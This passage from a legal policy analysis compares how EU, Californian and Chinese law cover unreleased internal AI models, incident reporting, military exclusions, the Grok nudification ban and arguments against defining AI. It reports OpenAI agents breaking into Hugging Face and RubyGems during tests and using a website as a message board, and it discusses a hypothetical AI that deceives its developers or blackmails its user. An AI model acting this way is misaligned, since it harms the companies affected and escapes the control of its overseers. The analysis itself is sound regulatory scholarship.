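The remedies fit unreleased models poorly as well. Under Article 93 the Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a refusal can lead to a fine. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, was more doubtful about the Office's powers. He told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. His doubt has more force for an unreleased model, because there is nothing to withdraw. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might limit a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would work on a model in testing, if the Act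 covers such models.

### The missing incident report

A provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no official report on the RubyGems incident, though the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious" fairly narrowly.

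It is unclear whether the Act required the RubyGems report, though Soares describes it as required. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be, and the researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the agents did. The duty to report may also not cover a model that is being tested. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not settle whether it does, since a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it must. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

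### A laboratory that keeps its strongest model

In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco takes this course. Its model exceeds the compute thresholds in both the EU and California, and its revenue exceeds $500 million. Engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use the model every day to write code and help design its successor.

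China's generative AI measures would not apply to the same laboratory in Hangzhou, however capable the model became and however long the company kept it in-house, and the model would need no filing, security assessment or labels. Under SB 53, the San Francisco laboratory has all the internal-use duties described above and must follow its own framework, but it does not have to publish a report on this model. The act also does not require the model to reach any particular level of safety.

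Under EU law, the engineers' coding assistant is an AI system, and the laboratory has arguably put it into service by giving it to the Dublin staff for the laboratory's own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

The same recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The laboratory would call its coding purely internal, and the Office would reply that the code ends up in products for sale. The Office also has a stronger argument, because the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

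The laboratory could instead claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which regulates small-scale experiments under controlled conditions more lightly than research aimed at a product. By that analogy, a model trained to study how AI systems deceive people might qualify, but one that helps build the next commercial release looks much more like product research. The laboratory could reply that EU data protection law interprets "scientific research" broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. But the AI Act requires research to be the "sole" purpose, and the laboratory's model also writes ordinary code.

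The Dublin engineers' use therefore probably brings the model within the Act, though recitals are not binding and a court might decide that they cannot extend the plain words of Article 2. The laboratory could close the Dublin accounts, so that the model was no longer used "in the Union", but this would not make the model less dangerous. If the Dublin office still ran code that the model had written in California, the Act might cover the coding assistant, because the Act applies to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That rule mentions only AI systems, and a coding assistant is not high-risk, so few duties would follow.

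| What happens to the model | China's generative AI measures | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its developers train and test it | Outside | Disputed; duties reach back if it later goes on sale | Inside, though "internal use" is undefined |
| Staff use it daily, some of them in the EU | Outside | Probably inside | Inside |
| Staff use it daily, all of them in California | Outside | Mostly outside | Inside |
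| It breaks into a company's systems during a test | Outside | Disputed | Inside, but perhaps nothing to report |
| Customers can buy access | Inside, if offered to the mainland public | Inside, if offered in the EU | Inside, with a public report |

### Reasons for the exemptions, and objections

One reason to exempt research is freedom of science, which recital 25 of the AI Act mentions expressly. A university group that trains a model to study how language models learn should not need a compliance department. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 operations partly because academic groups and non-profits had trained many of the smaller models purely for research.

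Proportionality is the other main reason. Many duties on general-purpose models exist to help the firms that build on them, and no firms build on an unreleased model. Imposing full duties from the first experiment might also discourage testing, since regulators would ask questions about every test that went wrong. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act in the European Parliament, wants clearer rules and dissuasive fines but does not want to ban research.

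Critics reply that a model can be dangerous before its launch. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability". Zhang notes that Hugging Face had security specialists and enough money to absorb the damage, and that it chose to cooperate with OpenAI instead of suing. The victims of a model that got into a hospital or an electricity grid might not know where the harm had come from.

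If courts read the exemptions broadly, the AI Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but miss the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, as Pistillo points out. The company would control how long this lasted, because it decides when testing ends.

There is a good case for exempting internal use from documentation and copyright summary requirements, which serve people outside the company. The case is weak for security and incident reporting, because a model can escape before anyone has bought it. SB 53 already divides duties roughly this way, with risk duties during internal use and a public report at release, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to cover the events of 2026. Regulators would also need to see what happens inside the laboratories, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in them.

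### Military and national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act still covers a border agency's use of a national-security surveillance program for ordinary policing. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so the developer of a publicly sold model keeps its duties even if a defence ministry builds a weapon system around it.

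China's generative AI measures contain no military exclusion, but one is hardly necessary because an army's internal software is not a service to the public. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the San Francisco laboratory supplied its otherwise internal model to one intelligence agency, that would count as deployment, and the laboratory would have to publish a report, which it could redact to protect national security.

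## Changing a definition, or doing without one

When a product appears that nobody foresaw, regulators have to work with the existing definitions until somebody changes them. In China an agency can change a definition in months. In the EU changing most definitions requires a vote of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and in the United States it usually requires a new statute. Some legal scholars would avoid the problem by leaving AI undefined and regulating its uses, its harms or the companies that build it.

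### Who may change the words

The CAC can put a new definition into a departmental rule without going to the legislature, but such a rule ranks below a statute and can impose only small fines of its own. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend China's practice of regulating one sector at a time and leaving a general AI law for later. They also want the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment raised to higher-level legislation when the time is right, to give them more authority. The definitions that determine who must register would presumably move into that legislation too, and the CAC could then no longer change them by itself.

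In the EU, the procedure for changing a definition depends on which document contains it. The Commission can revise its own guidelines without a vote, and it raised its indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold between the draft and the final text. But the guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, so a company can dispute the threshold in court.

The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission can change it only by a delegated act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, restates the procedure. The Commission notifies the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, of the act. Either can stop it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold notified on 1 February would normally take effect in early May, or in early August if one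 of them asked for more time.

The same provision lists every article under which the Commission has this power. It includes Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list in fields the Act already names. It does not include Article 3, which contains the definitions, or Article 5, which contains the bans, so changing the definition of "AI system" or "general-purpose AI model", or changing a ban, takes a full amendment.

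American legislatures change a definition by passing another statute, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 act in 2026. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature. Miranda Bogen, in her entry on SB 53 in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, calls this review critical because thresholds become outdated quickly and a small organisation may build a risky model that stays below them. The EU's procedure is stronger because a new threshold set by the Commission takes effect unless somebody objects, while California's threshold changes only if the legislature votes.

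### What *Loper Bright* changed

Congress used to rely on federal agencies to keep old wording up to date. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute ambiguous accepted the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view can persuade them but does not bind them.

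The FDA's exemption for clinical software is an example. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted any reasonable FDA view on whether a chatbot's explanation lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendation. Now the judge has to decide. The FDA can still relax the rule in practice, as it did in January 2026, because courts rarely force an agency to enforce the law. Agencies can therefore narrow an old definition more easily than they can extend it to a new product.

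Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term, for example by defining a frontier model as one that "the Secretary of Commerce specifies by rule". A court would then mainly ask whether the Secretary had stayed within that authority and acted reasonably. State courts follow their own rules on deference, so *Loper Bright* does not settle whether New York City's narrow reading of "substantially assist" would survive a challenge.

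### How long it took

| Event | Response | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | China's generative AI measures take effect, 15 August 2023 | 8.5 |
| ChatGPT's release | EU duties on general-purpose models begin, 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| ChatGPT's release | EU powers to enforce those duties begin, 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Death of a Character.AI user, 28 February 2024 | New York's law on AI companions takes effect, 5 November 2025 | 20 |
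| Death of a Character.AI user | China's companion measures take effect, 15 July 2026 | 28.5 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, early January 2026 | EU ban takes effect, 2 December 2026 | 11 |

The EU's figures for ChatGPT would be worse if the AI Act had not already been under negotiation when the product appeared. The year between the start of the Act's duties and the start of their enforcement also mattered. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed members of the European Parliament in May 2026, the AI Office's powers had not yet begun. *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) quotes an EU spokesperson as promising that the office would get access to models "if needed" once its powers began that August.

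The companion figures are less reliable, because companion apps existed years before that death and the public learned of it only months afterwards. Counting from the release of Replika in 2017 would make every government look slow. The table has no row for AI agents because China, the EU and the United States have no binding rule written specifically for them.

The amendment in the last row took not much longer than the CAC's rule on generative AI, even though a full amendment is the EU's slowest procedure.

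### Grok and the ban on "nudifier" apps

xAI's chatbot Grok also operates inside the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users began posting photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that tens of thousands of the images appeared to show children, and that the people undressed included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

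Nobody doubted that Grok was an AI system, but none of the AI Act's rules clearly prohibited it from making fake nudes of women. The ban on manipulative AI concerns systems that distort people's behaviour, and the women in the pictures had not been manipulated into doing anything. Image generation is not on the high-risk list. The transparency rules, which had not yet taken effect, require the maker of a deep fake to disclose that it is artificial, so a clearly labelled fake nude would comply with them.

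Other laws covered parts of the problem. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applies to Grok because X is a very large platform. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that the Act does not help against stand-alone nudification apps. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, adds that the Act mainly addresses how such images spread, and that national laws on making them vary widely.

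Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that the Commission had called the conduct illegal under existing European rules. In March the Commission told members of the European Parliament that the AI Act did not ban systems that generate sexually explicit deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). Both statements can be true, because publishing such an image can be unlawful even if selling the software that made it is not.

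On 15 January, 57 members of the Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, had asked the Commission to ban these apps under the AI Act. MLex (2026) noted that the Commission is supposed to review the list of banned practices every year and had missed its first deadline, in August 2025. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus contained no such ban. The Council introduced one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Parliament added its own version at the same time.

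The amendment moved quickly because the Omnibus was already on its way through the legislature. The Omnibus also had a deadline, because without it the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026. A separate bill on nudification apps would probably have taken much longer.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the bans and should have used the review procedure in Article 112. A review might have produced better evidence, but the Parliament and the Council would still have had to vote on any new ban, because the Commission cannot add one by delegated act.

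### What the Omnibus finally banned

The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The drafters did not want to outlaw every image generator, since people can misuse almost any of them. A provider therefore breaks the ban only if one of these is true:

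- the system's intended purpose is to produce such material;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

An app sold for undressing people in photographs is banned because of its purpose. Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed the other test, since thousands of users got such images by asking for them. If somebody strips the filters from an open-source model and builds a nudification app, the ban generally reaches that person and not the developer of the original model. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for that division in April, arguing that no developer can guarantee that nobody will get round its safeguards.

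The recitals exclude several kinds of image, including cartoons, medical images, clothes "try-on" pictures that expose nothing intimate, and "partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". Many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis, so the ban would miss many of the pictures that led to it.

The ban on using such a system applies only to deployers, a category that excludes private users. A man who uses one at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is therefore probably outside the ban, although he may be committing a crime under national law. The main target is the company that supplies the tool.

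Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for apps made for that purpose, but for a general tool like Grok the rule is closer to a duty to maintain good safeguards, and neglecting that duty carries the Act's highest fines.

This ban identifies the systems it covers by their output and by the lack of consent and safeguards. The term "AI system" does little to narrow its scope, except by excluding image-editing software that a person operates by hand.

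### The argument against defining AI

Nicholas Garcia, an editor of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, ends it with a chapter called "When Not to Define AI". Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, make a more general case against definitions of robots and AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to companies rather than to models or uses. Together, these works suggest an argument with four premises:

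- Nobody can draw a stable line around AI.
- Most of the harms are older than AI, so a law can name the harm or the use directly.
- Laws that do not name a technology last longer.
- Where the danger comes from the most advanced AI, a law can name the companies that develop it.

Garcia takes the difficulty of defining AI as a sign that the term covers a changing cluster of techniques, applications and business practices. Casey and Lemley doubt that a right definition exists. They warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person might count as one for owning a smartphone. They would have courts decide case by case what counts as a robot, using six functional criteria. Where a law must contain a definition, they want a short-lived one written by regulators rather than legislators. Federal regulators now need an express grant of power from Congress to write one.

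The main objection to doing without a definition is that people need to know in advance what the law requires of them. Case-by-case judgement works tolerably in a lawsuit after an accident, but a company that has to test or register a product needs to know before it sells one. EU legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because they thought providers could not tell whether the old one covered them. The US government currently provides an example of control without a definition. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer whose model is blocked this way cannot tell what it would have to change.

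**Naming the harm or the use.** Garcia points out that discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy all existed before modern AI, though AI can make them easier to commit on a large scale and harder to detect. Casey and Lemley say laws should "regulate verbs, not nouns". In the case of the hypothetical lender, a law against discriminatory refusals applies in the same way whether a regression, boosted trees or a prejudiced loan officer makes the decision, so nobody has to decide what "infers" means.

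But a law on uses needs definitions too. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions materially affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Because the bill defined "decision" so broadly, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. They concede that a judge might have rejected that reading as absurd, but the bill still moved the dispute from the meaning of "AI" to the meaning of "decision".

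A law on harms usually applies after the harm is done, and to whoever did it. In the Grok case that would have meant pursuing a vast number of often anonymous users, when one company could have stopped the images at the source.

The hardest cases for this premise are risks that are not tied to any identified use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that learns during training to deceive its developers, or that later blackmails its user. The user cannot detect the trait beforehand, and a legislature cannot list every use of a general model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they were not carrying out a listed regulated use, such as screening job applicants. Laws against hacking apply to some such events, but they don't require a company to keep its tests contained.

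**Laws that last longer.** Garcia gives examples from telecommunications and copyright law. Early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made it hard to classify networks that send data in packets. Internet copyright law relied on a central company to take down infringing files, so it suited large platforms much better than networks where users exchange files directly.

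These examples show that laws become outdated when they contain assumptions about how things work. Leaving out the word "AI" does not remove such assumptions. Casey and Lemley themselves point out that US vehicle safety standards presumed a human driver and could have kept self-driving cars off the road without mentioning AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly criticize rules on uses, which they think write today's ways of doing business into law. But some definitions of technology last, and the E-SIGN Act's definition of "electronic agent" has lasted well since 2000.

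### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI companies with banks. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution because a failure in a bank's internal procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product, by contrast, because it does not change after it leaves the factory.

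Under a spending test, which companies the law covers does not depend on two awkward questions about training compute. The first is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy. The second is whether a small model counts as a frontier model if the company trained it using a more efficient design that a large model discovered.

It also covers dangers that are not properties of any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it, and the risk would come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applied only after a model had shown a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such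 abilities.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one company in banking and labour law, and that this would be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their answer on small firms is much weaker. A start-up that spent $50 million distilling a large model's skills into a small one would be far below the threshold. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, the law would not cover most of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate such models. They mention strict limits on possessing them, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy public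 investment in defences.

Their proposal also needs a definition of AI, because its sample clause has to specify which research counts. The clause refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and to reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", the kind of comparison with people that Schuett criticised. The vagueness does less damage here, because a company that spends a billion dollars a year on such research is seldom unsure whether it is developing AI, while a bank that uses a regression often is.

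SB 53 combines the two approaches. A developer comes under the law because of the compute used to train its model, and many of its duties then concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step. Their spending test, unlike California's revenue test, would cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales.

The table compares the alternatives on four systems, assuming that the law on uses covers lending and intimate images and that the law on companies has the $1 billion threshold.

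| System | Law on uses | Law on harms | Law on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's logistic-regression credit score | Inside | Inside if it discriminates | Outside |
| A nudification app from a two-person firm | Inside | The user is inside; the firm may not be | Outside |
| A leading laboratory's model that only its own staff use | Mostly outside | Inside only once it harms someone | Inside |
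| A small firm's model that could help make a biological weapon | Outside unless the legislature has foreseen that use | Inside only once it harms someone | Outside |

None of the three would reliably reach the small firm before its model did any harm. A law could do so only by describing the model itself, and a compute threshold would miss the model if the firm had trained it with little compute. That leaves a definition based on what the model can do, which requires tests that regulators trust and a way to find the firms that should take them. Garcia accepts that legislators often cannot avoid defining AI, but advises them to ask first whether the purpose of the law depends on the technology. It mostly does not for credit scoring, but it does for a model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.
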